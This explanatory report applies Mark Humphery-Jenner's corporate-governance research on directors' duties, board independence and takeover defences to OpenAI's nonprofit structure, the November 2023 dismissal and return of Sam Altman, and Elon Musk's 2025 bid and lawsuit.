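# Mark Humphery-Jenner's work on corporate governance and the OpenAI board crisis

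## Humphery-Jenner's work and OpenAI's nonprofit structure

Mark Humphery-Jenner is an associate professor of finance at UNSW Business School in Sydney, Australia. He studies corporate governance, which concerns who runs a company, whom they answer to, and who can remove them. He also comments on the subject for newspapers and websites. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, is an unusual case in the field. From 2019 it was under nonprofit control, meaning that a charity's board had the final say over a business with outside investors. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days agreed to take him back.

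### Career and commentary

Humphery-Jenner trained in finance and law. His UNSW staff page, *Associate Professor Mark Humphery-Jenner*, lists doctorates from UNSW, Tilburg and Leiden, master's degrees from Columbia and the University of Washington, and first-class degrees in commerce and law from UNSW. The UNSW doctorate is in finance and dates from 2012, according to Board Agenda's *Mark Humphery-Jenner*. He has also worked in investment banking and consulted for hedge funds.

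Many of Humphery-Jenner's journal articles in UNSW's *Select Publications* cover takeovers, shareholder lawsuits against companies, and chief executives who overrate their firms' prospects. Others cover private equity, venture capital in China, and why financial reports have become so hard to read. His public commentary is broader. An older UNSW profile page lists columns on Uber's governance, Snapchat's share structure and the decline of Pokémon Go, and a near-weekly slot on a Turkish news channel through much of 2021. Since 2023 he has written a good deal about Australian tax and politics.

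Humphery-Jenner appears to have published nothing about OpenAI. UNSW's lists of his articles, chapters, submissions and media pieces run into 2026, and no title on them refers to the company. Nor does any article on *Mark Humphery-Jenner*, his author page at BusinessThink, the business school's magazine. UNSW labels its lists "Select", so a short piece or an interview could be missing. Toby Walsh, a UNSW computer scientist, covered Altman's dismissal for BusinessThink in *Who is OpenAI’s Sam Altman, and why does it matter*, and predicted that the company would struggle to raise funds. That week, Humphery-Jenner was due to present a conference paper in Hobart on overconfident chief executives and workplace accidents. Any application of his arguments to OpenAI is therefore an inference from his general writing, and he might well reject it.

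Judging by titles, his work on universities comes closest to the governance of organisations without shareholders. UNSW's media list includes a 2025 *Spectator Australia* column by him headlined "Universities should be run as businesses", which hints at his sympathies.

### Whom directors serve

Shareholders fund a large company but do not run it. They elect directors, the directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive decides where most of the money goes. The agency problem is the risk that people who run an organisation serve themselves rather than those they ought to serve. Managers may overpay themselves, buy a rival because they enjoy running a bigger firm, or stop trying. Shareholders find this hard to police because managers know far more about the business.

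Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the organisation and its purpose rather than for personal gain. Humphery-Jenner has a firm view of what that purpose is for companies.

In *What do officers and directors really need to know about ESG?*, Humphery-Jenner examines how directors' duties apply to environmental and social projects. He writes that directors must act in good faith for the corporation, not for third parties, and he interprets the corporation's interest as its shareholders' wealth. They must inform themselves properly before they decide, and they must not use their positions improperly to gain an advantage for themselves or anyone else. The advantage need not be financial, since promoting a favourite cause counts. He gives the example of an oil refiner that could improve its environmental score by giving up refining, which would also wreck its business. In his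 view, an activist who joined the board and stopped production to advance a personal agenda would have broken the law, even if the activist believed that doing so was good.

He allows for social spending but wants directors to judge it by net present value, which is what a project's future cash flows are worth today, discounted at the company's cost of capital, minus what the project costs. Suppose the refiner spends $10 million on filters to avoid a $12 million fine two years later. If capital costs 8% a year, avoiding the fine is worth about $10.3 million today, so the filters pass the test. At 10%, it is worth about $9.9 million, so they fail. Cleaner air for the neighbours counts only if it brings the company better sales, happier staff, cheaper finance or less trouble with regulators.

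The evidence he offers is thinner than his conclusion. Firms with better ESG ratings tend to earn lower stock returns, he reports, especially where the rating agencies agree with one another. He then concedes that the pattern could come from cheaper equity capital, or from investors having overpaid for green shares earlier, as well as from worse performance. So the article leans mostly on the law, and there he takes a step beyond the duty as he describes it. Acting for the corporation and enriching its shareholders come to much the same thing in an ordinary company, most of the time. In a charity, which has no shareholders, they cannot. (He also has a chapter on directors' social and environmental duties in the Asian Development Bank's *Climate Change and Climate Finance* (2023), which came out two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.)

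All this matters less if shareholders cannot act against directors who ignore them. Humphery-Jenner looked at such a company in *Why Meta shareholders can do little about Mark Zuckerberg*, which he wrote in November 2022 and first published in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had just cut 11,000 jobs, and its shares had fallen from US$345 to US$101 in a year. He argued that shareholders at a typical listed company would have put the chief executive under serious pressure.

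Zuckerberg was safe because Meta has two classes of shares. The class A shares bought by the public carry one vote each, while the class B shares held by a few investors carry ten. Meta had about 2.3 billion class A shares and 412.86 million class B shares, so class B made up 15% of the stock but had about 4.1 billion of the 6.4 billion votes, or 64%. Zuckerberg owned about 13.6% of the company but controlled more than 57% of the votes, so the other shareholders could not vote him out.

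Finance scholars call this entrenchment, meaning that directors or managers take steps to make themselves hard to remove. Humphery-Jenner thinks it is harmful. He writes that companies with dual-class shares invest less efficiently, make worse takeovers and pay their executives more. Unhappy investors can only sell, and he wants regulators to recognise the danger of allowing such structures at all. He had warned investors off Snapchat's shares on similar grounds in 2017. Meta is an awkward example for his argument, since its shares had regained their old level by early 2024 under the same man with the same voting power. Neither Meta's slump nor its recovery is enough to show whether the pattern holds across many companies.

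### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). Its legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) benefits humanity. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, stresses the importance of that wording. OpenAI is trying to build such a system, but the mission doesn't require it to, so a board could in principle serve the mission by building more slowly or not at all.

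Research of this kind needs enormous amounts of computing, and donors were not going to pay for it. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a capped-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, whose investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. Longterm Wiki's summary of OpenAI's page on the structure gives the cap as 100 times the investment, which was the figure for first-round investors. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

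A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the investor kept $1 billion and the other $500 million went to the nonprofit. If it earned $400 million, the investor kept all of it.

Most investments never come near a hundredfold return, so in all but extraordinary outcomes these investors wanted the same things as any others, and the cap gave them no reason to favour caution. The cap determined who would own the wealth if artificial general intelligence made one company extremely rich, but OpenAI relied on its board for restraint before that point.

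OpenAI's directors had unusual freedom. Fortune (2023) explained that the board could dismiss Altman because it had no shareholders to answer to, and quoted the company's charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In most private companies the main investors take board seats, but a companion Fortune (2023) article reported that OpenAI's key investors had no power at board level. Not for Private Gain lists further safeguards from this period, including a commitment to a board with an independent majority and nonprofit ownership of artificial general intelligence once it was developed. The charter also contained a "stop-and-assist" promise that if another safety-minded project came close to building such a system first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. A company run on Humphery-Jenner's principles could hardly make that promise, because it would have to give up its main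 business just when that business was about to become most valuable.

### Where the design parts from his standard

In his refinery example, Humphery-Jenner treats it as misconduct for a director to halt the company's main activity for the sake of a cause. OpenAI, by contrast, deliberately gave its directors that power. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out that the charter gave Helen Toner, then a board member, the power to halt the work on artificial general intelligence.

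A smaller decision might be whether to hold back a new model for six months of safety tests. Directors applying a net present value test would weigh the sales lost to rivals against the costs of the lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity that the tests might prevent. If the lost sales outweighed those costs, they would release the model. OpenAI's directors could still hold it back if they judged that it endangered people who would never be customers.

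Humphery-Jenner's argument does not commit him to saying that OpenAI's directors broke the law. His legal premise is that directors serve the organisation rather than outsiders, and in a charity whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity, the investors are the outsiders. He also writes about Australian company law, whereas Delaware law governed OpenAI's charity. The activist in his example smuggles a private cause into a business that exists for something else. OpenAI already had its cause when the investors put in their money, and they accepted those terms.

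OpenAI's nonprofit structure conflicts mainly with Humphery-Jenner's idea of good governance, which he says benefits shareholders "tautologically", that is, by definition. If good governance means that, a structure designed to let directors overrule investors fails the test whether or not it makes AI safer, so people who defend OpenAI's design have to reject the definition. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) places OpenAI in a rival "stakeholderist" tradition, in which boards also weigh the interests of employees, consumers, the surrounding community and the environment.

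Meta is also an imperfect parallel. Its chief executive controls the shareholder vote, so nobody can dismiss him. OpenAI's directors could dismiss its chief executive, and outsiders could not remove the directors.

### The case for a board free of investors

If an AI system contributed to a catastrophe, most of the loss would fall on strangers, and the company's shareholders could lose no more than their shares were worth. A net present value calculation would leave out the losses to strangers. Humphery-Jenner's approach in effect leaves those losses to governments, whose regulations affect cash flows and so force directors to take notice. That seems reasonable for oil refining, which has decades of environmental law behind it. But in 2019 governments had written hardly any law on advanced AI, so OpenAI tried to build the restraint into the company itself. *Artificial Intelligence Developments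 in the Law* similarly explains the wide discretion of the boards at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic as a counterweight to the pressure to maximise profit.

Within days of Altman's dismissal, Joanne Gray, a media scholar at the University of Sydney, defended the arrangement. In *Should OpenAI's board have fired Sam Altman?*, Gray (2023) wrote that it was good that the board had the power to fire him, whether or not it was right to use it, and argued that big technology companies could do with more accountability. The Meta article gives her point some support, since Meta's shareholders lack a board that can remove a powerful founder. Jason Schloetzer, who teaches business administration at Georgetown University, was more guarded. He told Fortune that the nonprofit structure was sensible given OpenAI's strategy, but that the pressure to make money from the technology was perhaps "just too great".

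### The case against

Charities also have an agency problem. Directors who own no shares have no financial reason to cut corners on safety, but they also bear no loss if they misjudge it. "Benefit humanity" is so broad that a board could cite it to justify either racing ahead of less careful rivals or shutting the laboratory down, and outsiders would have no figure to check its decision against. Shareholder value is a narrow standard, but people can see when directors fail to meet it.

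Nor could anyone vote these directors out. The public had no vote, investors had no seats, and the board filled its own vacancies. In his article on Meta, Humphery-Jenner blames protection from shareholders for "self-interested, complacent and lazy management". At OpenAI, he would probably worry less about pay than about what he calls managers' "pet projects". Directors could use other people's money to pursue their own theory of AI risk, and keep their seats even if the theory was wrong.

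State attorneys general had some hold over OpenAI's nonprofit directors because they can enforce a charity's purpose. That is why Not for Private Gain addressed its letter to those of California and Delaware. But an attorney general has many charities to watch and is poorly placed to second-guess a decision about when to release a model. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes Altman's return in November 2023 to pressure from Microsoft, which was both investor and supplier, and from a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. Neither had a board seat or owed any duty to the mission.

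## Board control of powerful chief executives and the removal of Sam Altman

Humphery-Jenner has twice tested whether a stronger board gets better results from a difficult chief executive. Both studies start from the rule changes that followed the Enron accounting scandal. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ tightened their listing rules. Listed companies now needed a majority of independent directors (roughly, people who do not work for the company) on the board and only independent directors on the audit committee. Some companies already had such boards, but the rest had to change theirs.

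Researchers find the 2002 change useful because it came from outside the companies. Powerful chief executives often influence who sits on their boards, so if companies with weak boards do badly, the fault may lie with the boards or with the chief executives who chose them.

### Overconfident chief executives

*Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015) studied chief executives who overrate their firms' prospects. It identified them by how they handled their stock options, which let an executive buy shares at a fixed price. A chief executive's salary and reputation already depend on one company, so a prudent one uses the options as soon as the rules allow and sells the shares. One who keeps valuable options is betting that the share price will rise further. The paper measured this confidence by dividing the profit available on each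 option by the share price. For example, an option to buy a $50 share for $20 offers a $30 profit, which gives a score of 0.6.

An earlier draft, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), sets out the estimates, and the published figures may differ from them. It covers about 22,000 company-years from 1992 to 2012. The central test is a regression that explains the next year's capital spending as a share of the company's assets:

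capital spending = β₁ × after + β₂ × confidence + β₃ × (confidence × after) + controls

"After" equals 1 from 2002 onwards and 0 before, so β₂ measures the extra spending that went with confidence before the Act, and β₃ measures how that link changed afterwards. Comparing companies within the same industry, Banerjee and colleagues estimated β₂ at 1.883 and β₃ at −1.401. The link therefore fell to 0.482, a drop of about three-quarters. When they compared each company with itself over time, the drop was a little under two-thirds.

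Companies with overconfident chief executives also took less risk after 2002, paid more dividends and rose in market value relative to their assets. Investors reacted no better to their acquisitions in the days around an announcement, though the buyers did better over longer periods.

Many other things happened around 2002, including the end of the dot-com boom, so the researchers looked separately at companies that had met the new board rules before they were introduced. The effects mostly disappeared in those companies, which is the researchers' best evidence that the reforms mattered. But only about 7,500 of the company-years had the necessary board data, and effects are harder to detect in a smaller sample. The Act also made executives certify their accounts and raised the penalties for fraud, so the study cannot show that independent directors alone caused the effects.

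Other researchers have questioned the improved profits. Hsieh, Bedard and Johnstone (2014) found that before the Act, companies with overconfident chief executives were more likely to make their earnings look better, for example by speeding up cash flows. An article from the Wisconsin School of Business reports that some of this continued after the Act passed, and concludes that at least part of the improvement Banerjee and colleagues found came from steps that build no long-term value.

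The options measure also has a problem. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared a standard version of it with detailed personality assessments. Executives who held their options too long had many of the traits associated with overconfidence, but they also tended to score lower on general ability. A board that appears to be restraining overconfidence may therefore sometimes be correcting ordinary mistakes.

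### Powerful chief executives

*Powerful CEOs and Corporate Governance* (Humphery-Jenner, Islam and colleagues, 2022) shifts the focus from chief executives' temperament to the power their position gives them. Its index of power has five parts: whether the chief executive founded the company, also chairs the board, holds the other top titles, has served longer than is typical in the industry, and owns more of the company than is typical. Power and overconfidence are nearly uncorrelated (about −0.03).

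In a pre-publication draft, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues began with 2,622 US companies between 1992 and 2011. They could check the earlier boards of 1,070 of them, and 524 of those fell short of the 2002 rules. Among the 524, they compared companies with powerful chief executives to those without. The table shows the differences implied by the draft's estimates.

| Companies with powerful chief executives, against the others | Before the rules | After the rules |
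|---|---|---|
| Research and development spending | 3.8% lower | 1.6% higher |
| Patents | 3.5% fewer | about 4% more |
| Capital spending | 2.7% higher | about 0.6% lower |

The effects are modest. The draft puts the companies' later lead in patents at 8%, but that figure is the total change from a starting point behind the other companies, so the lead itself was smaller. The patents result is also the weakest, because patents also rose under powerful chief executives at companies that already met the rules. The researchers accept that they cannot attribute that increase to the law. Their takeover result loses statistical significance when they exclude companies with two classes of shares, like Meta.

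The chief executives did not become less powerful by the index after 2002, but their boards were better able to question them, and they seem to have spent the money a little more wisely. Humphery-Jenner therefore objects to powerful chief executives whom nobody can check, a position more favourable to strong leaders than his article on Mark Zuckerberg might suggest.

### Advice on choosing a successor

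Boards also create the problem by promoting overconfident executives. UNSW BusinessThink's *Succession planning checklist* describes research by Humphery-Jenner, his UNSW colleague Lili Dai and others on 10,595 senior executives at US firms from 1994 to 2016. Overconfident executives were more likely to become chief executive, especially where the directors were entrenched or sat on several other boards. Directors with little time can mistake luck for skill when an executive's big risk succeeds. Slides for the study, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues' *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs*, report that higher confidence raises an internal candidate's chance of getting the job from about 25% to 30%.

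The researchers advise boards to survey the whole pool of candidates before they need a new chief executive. They also advise companies to limit how many other boards their directors sit on, choose directors for skill and expertise, and where possible give them shares, so that a bad appointment costs them money. Humphery-Jenner doesn't want boards to avoid confident candidates altogether. He compares executive confidence to financial risk, which has drawbacks and benefits, and thinks a company in need of renewal might reasonably want a more confident chief executive.

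He has also written about dismissals, in a 2018 column for the *South China Morning Post* headlined "Think twice before forcing change at the top of a company", which appears on UNSW's older list of his columns.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had shrunk from nine members to six during 2023. Three worked for the company: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The others were technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

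On 10 November Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, praised this arrangement in Paris. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, he asked his audience whether they would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a company controlled by one person, by which he meant Meta.

A week later, on Friday 17 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner voted to dismiss Altman. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening. They said in a public statement that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. According to Fortune, the company told employees over the weekend that the cause was a "breakdown in communications" and not financial,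 safety or security malpractice.

The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She soon began working to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory.

On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter telling the directors to resign and bring Altman back. They warned that they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

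Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he agreed to an outside investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

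### Later accounts

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation. OpenAI published only a summary of its findings, in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning key people or letting Altman answer their concerns. That month OpenAI returned Altman to the board and added three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the delivery company Instacart.

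Toner gave her side two months later. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT and that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She said he had an innocent-sounding explanation whenever they raised a concern. In the same interview, she accused him of concealing that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and of misinforming the board about the company's safety procedures. By her account, no single incident was decisive, but the directors had stopped believing him.

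Sutskever's October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports part of this. He testified that he had written the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked much of the material with other people it concerned, and he thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

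The directors had more evidence than their statement implied, though they had tested little of it. Toner and Sutskever both took part in the dismissal and had an interest in justifying it, while OpenAI's summary of the investigation came from a company that Altman was running again. All three accounts agree that the directors acted because they no longer trusted him.

### The power to dismiss and the power to make it last

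WilmerHale thought the directors had the legal power to remove Altman, and nobody has shown otherwise. The directors could also appoint a new chief executive, but in practice they depended on staff, who could resign rather than work for the replacement, and on Microsoft, which held a licence to use much of OpenAI's technology and could offer those staff jobs.

*Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023), which came out five months before Altman's dismissal, describes a similar situation. It argues that some chief executives have significant power over their boards because investors believe, rightly or not, that nobody else could do the job as well. A conscientious director might conclude that the chief executive had behaved badly and still keep him, because dismissing him would cost the company more than keeping him.

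OpenAI's mission allowed its directors to accept that loss, and even to let the company fail. Microsoft's offer made that choice much less attractive, because Altman and hundreds of staff would have carried on the same work inside an ordinary listed company. The nonprofit would have been left in control of a company with almost no staff.

Employees had reasons besides loyalty to Altman for threatening to move to Microsoft. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Toner has also said that people inside the company told staff that either Altman would return immediately or the company would be destroyed. It is impossible to know how many employees would have gone to Microsoft, because the directors gave way before anyone had to decide.

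### Testing the case against the research

Most of Altman's power came from his staff and from Microsoft, which Humphery-Jenner's index of power does not measure. Being a founder would have raised his score, but he would still have scored low. Brockman chaired the board and held the title of president, Altman said he owned no shares in the company, and he had been chief executive for only about four years.

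The board would have failed the 2002 listing rules, at least on a simple reading. Three of its six members were employees, so the outsiders fell one short of a majority and needed Sutskever's vote to act. When he changed his mind, they lost the only insider on their side. The research offers no basis for predicting trouble in the week of Altman's removal. Both studies follow companies over many years, and Humphery-Jenner and colleagues got much the same results after dropping companies that changed their chief executive around 2002, so the improvements they report come from directors supervising a chief executive who stays.

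If the studies apply to OpenAI, they apply to the years before the dismissal, when a majority of outside directors might have insisted on hearing about ChatGPT before the public did and on written reports about safety procedures. Even that is doubtful, because the studies cover US companies in the main stock indexes, which have published accounts, a daily share price, and executives who face penalties for false reports. OpenAI's directors had none of those sources of information, and they complained publicly that their chief executive did not give them enough.

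The outcomes are also a bad fit. Higher dividends and better takeovers are good for shareholders, but neither study measures whether a company kept to a public purpose.

The studies also give no grounds for calling Altman overconfident. Their main measure of overconfidence is based on stock options, and Altman said he held no equity in OpenAI. Banerjee and colleagues also counted how often newspapers described a chief executive as confident or cautious. A researcher could do the same for Altman, but press coverage from 2023 might reflect the excitement over AI more than his own confidence.

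### Competing explanations

The board's power to dismiss Altman, which Joanne Gray defends, was a weak check because the directors could not make the dismissal last, but it had some effect. Altman returned without his board seat and had to accept an investigation, neither of which the directors had managed to impose on him before. Those gains were temporary, however, and three of the four directors who had challenged him were gone, so the next board had good reason to hesitate before trying to dismiss him again.

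Alnoor Ebrahim, who teaches management at Tufts University, put more weight on OpenAI's structure. He argued in The Conversation that its mixture of charity and business had fuelled the clash because the two sides have conflicting aims. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* similarly urged readers to focus on governance rather than on a fight between AI "doomers" and techno-capitalists. Toner and McCauley came to a similar view, writing that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not be relied on to withstand profit incentives without government regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024).

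The structure only partly explains why the directors acted. It had been in place for four years without a crisis of this kind, and any company's board might dismiss a chief executive it thought was lying. The structure also helps explain why the directors failed. The charity had given employees and Microsoft a large financial interest in the business but no formal say in it, so when they objected, they could only threaten to leave.

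Others blame the directors, who had no lasting successor ready, surprised their largest investor, and never told the staff what Altman had done. Some of this was deliberate. Toner has said that Altman would have done everything he could to stop the plan if he had learned of it, which is plausible given what happened when he did. But the need for secrecy before the vote doesn't explain why the directors still had not given employees a reason to stay by Monday, when they had nothing left to hide from Altman.

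Humphery-Jenner's general advice best fits OpenAI's handling of succession, although applying it here is an inference. He tells boards to know the candidates before they need a new chief executive. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in three days, and the first wanted Altman back. His suggestion that directors own shares would have been harder to follow, because OpenAI wanted independent directors specifically for their lack of a financial stake. Governance experts told Fortune (2023) that they were not convinced by the three members of the replacement board, one of whom, D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss Altman.

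## Takeover bids, Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's restructuring

Fifteen months after Altman's return, Elon Musk led a bid for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a competitor, xAI. Humphery-Jenner had written about Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter, which he thought Twitter's directors were wrong to resist.

### Twitter's poison pill

In April 2022 Musk offered to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion in total. The board responded with a poison pill, a plan under which, if any bidder's stake passed 15%, the other shareholders could buy more shares at a discount.

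Suppose a company has 1,000 shares worth $40 each, and a bidder buys 150 of them. The pill lets the other shareholders buy one new share at $20 for each share they hold. If they all do, the company has 1,850 shares and the bidder's stake falls from 15% to about 8%. The discounted shares also lower the price to about $31, so the bidder's $6,000 holding is worth about $4,600. A sensible bidder therefore stops short of the limit and tries to persuade the directors or replace them.

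In *Twitter demonstrates why poison pills are bad for shareholders*, Humphery-Jenner objects that a pill lets directors reject a takeover bid on the shareholders' behalf. He starts from his usual premise that directors should maximise shareholders' wealth. A bid usually offers shareholders more than the market price but threatens the directors' positions, and a weak board can use a pill to protect itself. He therefore thinks that directors who adopt one must show how they will create more value than the bid would, allowing for risk and delay.

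He thought Twitter's directors had not done so. Musk's offer was 18% above the previous day's share price and about 50% above the price before he began buying shares. Goldman Sachs had recently set a 12-month target of only $30, and no rival bidder had appeared. Australia forbids poison pills. In the US, Twitter's shareholders could try to vote the pill out or challenge it in court, but Humphery-Jenner warned that a vote is hard to organise and that US courts generally presume directors acted properly.

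The usual argument for a poison pill is that it buys time to find another bidder or to make the first one pay more. Humphery-Jenner accepts that this can happen, but he thought Twitter had already had ample opportunity to explain its plans. *Pills and Partisans* (2020), a law review article that builds formal models of takeovers, partly supports the argument. In its models, directors know more about their company than outsiders do, and takeover defences help them get more money out of a bidder. The bidder bears the cost, so society as a whole is no better off.

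The outcome doesn't fit either argument very well. Twitter's board accepted the offer within two weeks at the original price, so the pill neither kept the directors in place nor won the shareholders more money. Humphery-Jenner had written that Musk would pay "imminently and in cash", but Musk put the deal on hold in May, tried to withdraw in July, and completed it in October only after Twitter had sued him. A jury later found that he had defrauded Twitter's shareholders by threatening to walk away, and he appealed in November 2026, as The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026) reported. The bid also carried risk, so it needed the same adjustment that Humphery-Jenner asked the directors to make to their own plans.

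### The evidence on takeover defences

Humphery-Jenner argues more broadly that companies with more takeover defences tend to be worth less, partly because their managers invest badly. *The Sources of Value Destruction in Acquisitions by Entrenched Managers* (Harford, Humphery-Jenner and Powell, 2012) examined 3,935 acquisitions by listed US companies between 1990 and 2005. Entrenched managers tended to avoid buying private companies, although such purchases usually work out better. When they did buy one, they preferred to pay cash. Paying in shares would have given the seller a large stake and a reason to watch them closely. On average, entrenched managers paid lower premiums than other managers, but the businesses they bought were a much worse fit.

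That study looks at entrenched companies as buyers, so it is only indirect evidence on whether a board should refuse a bid for its own company. In *Takeover Defenses as Drivers of Innovation and Value-Creation* (2013), Humphery-Jenner found an exception for companies that are hard for investors to value. Their shares may trade too cheaply, which attracts opportunistic bidders, and managers who fear such a bid may neglect long-term projects. Among these companies, those with stronger defences made acquisitions that created more wealth for shareholders and more often increased innovation. He argued that the exception did not apply to Twitter, because it was an established company that many analysts followed.

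More recent evidence is less favourable to Humphery-Jenner's 2022 claim that poison pills appeared to cause harm on average. Companies often adopt a pill because they expect a bid, so simply comparing companies with and without one can mislead. In *Poison Pills in the Shadow of the Law*, Cremers, Sepe and colleagues (2025) instead used the fact that US states strengthened the right to adopt pills at different times. Company values rose after these laws passed, especially at innovative companies whose assets were mostly intangible. This makes his claim hard to maintain as a general rule, though it is consistent with his earlier finding about innovative companies.

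### A billionaire with a good cause

The Twitter article barely covers the bidder's motives, a subject Humphery-Jenner discussed in *Should billionaires drive company policy?*. That article is about the software billionaire Mike Cannon-Brookes and AGL, an Australian electricity company that owned large coal-fired power stations. Cannon-Brookes held 11.28% of AGL's shares and wanted it to give up fossil fuels sooner. After failing to buy the company, he blocked its plan to split in two.

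Humphery-Jenner answers no to the question in his title, even if the cause is good or the billionaire owns most of the shares. Shareholders differ on whether they would accept lower returns for lower emissions, so he thinks directors should pursue the value of the company as a whole. Directors owe nothing extra to the shareholders who backed their election. He wanted AGL's board to judge its coal plants like any other investment. Coal prices had surged in 2022, but the Loy Yang power station was in poor repair and fossil-fuel projects had reportedly become more expensive to finance, so he accepted there might be a business case for closing plants early.

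Cannon-Brookes later won changes to the board. In *Mike Cannon-Brookes shakes up AGL's board of directors. What's next?*, Humphery-Jenner described shareholders as almost in a "civil war", with some worried about "board capture".

Humphery-Jenner favoured Musk's bid for Twitter and resisted Cannon-Brookes's influence over AGL. The two articles are consistent because Musk offered to buy out every Twitter shareholder at the same price, while Cannon-Brookes could change AGL's direction without paying anything to the shareholders who disagreed with him.

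### The bid for OpenAI's nonprofit

On 10 February 2025 Musk's group offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. According to Fortune (2025), Altman was then planning to free the business from the nonprofit's control and compensate the nonprofit, reportedly with about half of Musk's offer. Musk said he wanted OpenAI to go back to being open-source and focused on safety.

The board unanimously rejected the bid four days later. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, accused Musk of trying to disrupt a competitor, and OpenAI wrote to Musk's lawyer that the offer was "not in the best interests of OAI's mission", as *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 Billion Bid for Control of the Company* (2025) reported. *OpenAI board rejects Elon Musk-led $97 billion purchase offer* (2025) notes that Taylor had also led Twitter's board when Musk began his takeover there.

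Humphery-Jenner's argument about Twitter does not apply directly to OpenAI, because a charity has no shareholders who could weigh an offer against the market price and collect the premium, as Twitter's could with Musk's $54.20 a share. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, explained in *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (Goldman, 2025) that a nonprofit's assets can be sold but the nonprofit itself cannot. Any money Musk paid would have had to go towards a nonprofit's mission, and he would not have controlled the nonprofit's board unless the contract said otherwise.

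The directors therefore had to decide whether $97.4 billion would do more for the mission than control of OpenAI. They had good reason to think it would not, because the charity could not easily buy that much influence over artificial general intelligence elsewhere.

The price was harder for the directors to defend, because Altman's plan also involved the charity giving up control in return for compensation. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, told Goldman that the bid "sets a floor", since the directors would have to explain why they were accepting less or how their own plan was better. According to another Fortune (2025) article, Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School similarly thought that the board could safely refuse the bid but could not ignore what it implied about the price.

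Humphery-Jenner's suspicion of directors fits OpenAI better than his faith in bidders does. If a company's leaders want to buy something from the charity that controls them, for less than an outsider has offered, he would presumably want a detailed explanation. But Musk was not a typical bidder. He offered to drop the bid if OpenAI abandoned its conversion, so he may have cared more about stopping it than about buying the assets.

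### The lawsuit

Musk was also suing to stop the conversion. He had given OpenAI about $45 million in its early years and argued that he did so on the condition that it remain a nonprofit. He withdrew his first lawsuit in June 2024 and filed a second in August.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion before a trial. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, reported that she rejected three of Musk's four arguments, two of them on antitrust law. The third was that OpenAI's directors had a personal financial interest in the deal. She ruled only that Musk and his co-plaintiff, a former OpenAI director, lacked legal standing to raise it.

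Musk's remaining argument was that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would legally bind OpenAI to the purpose he gave the money for. He had emails to support this but no contract. In September 2017 he told Altman that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure". The judge called Musk's chance of success "a toss-up", which was too low for an injunction, but indicated that she would lean towards blocking the conversion if he proved there was a trust. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, compared a donor without a contract to a parent who wants to choose a grown child's career.

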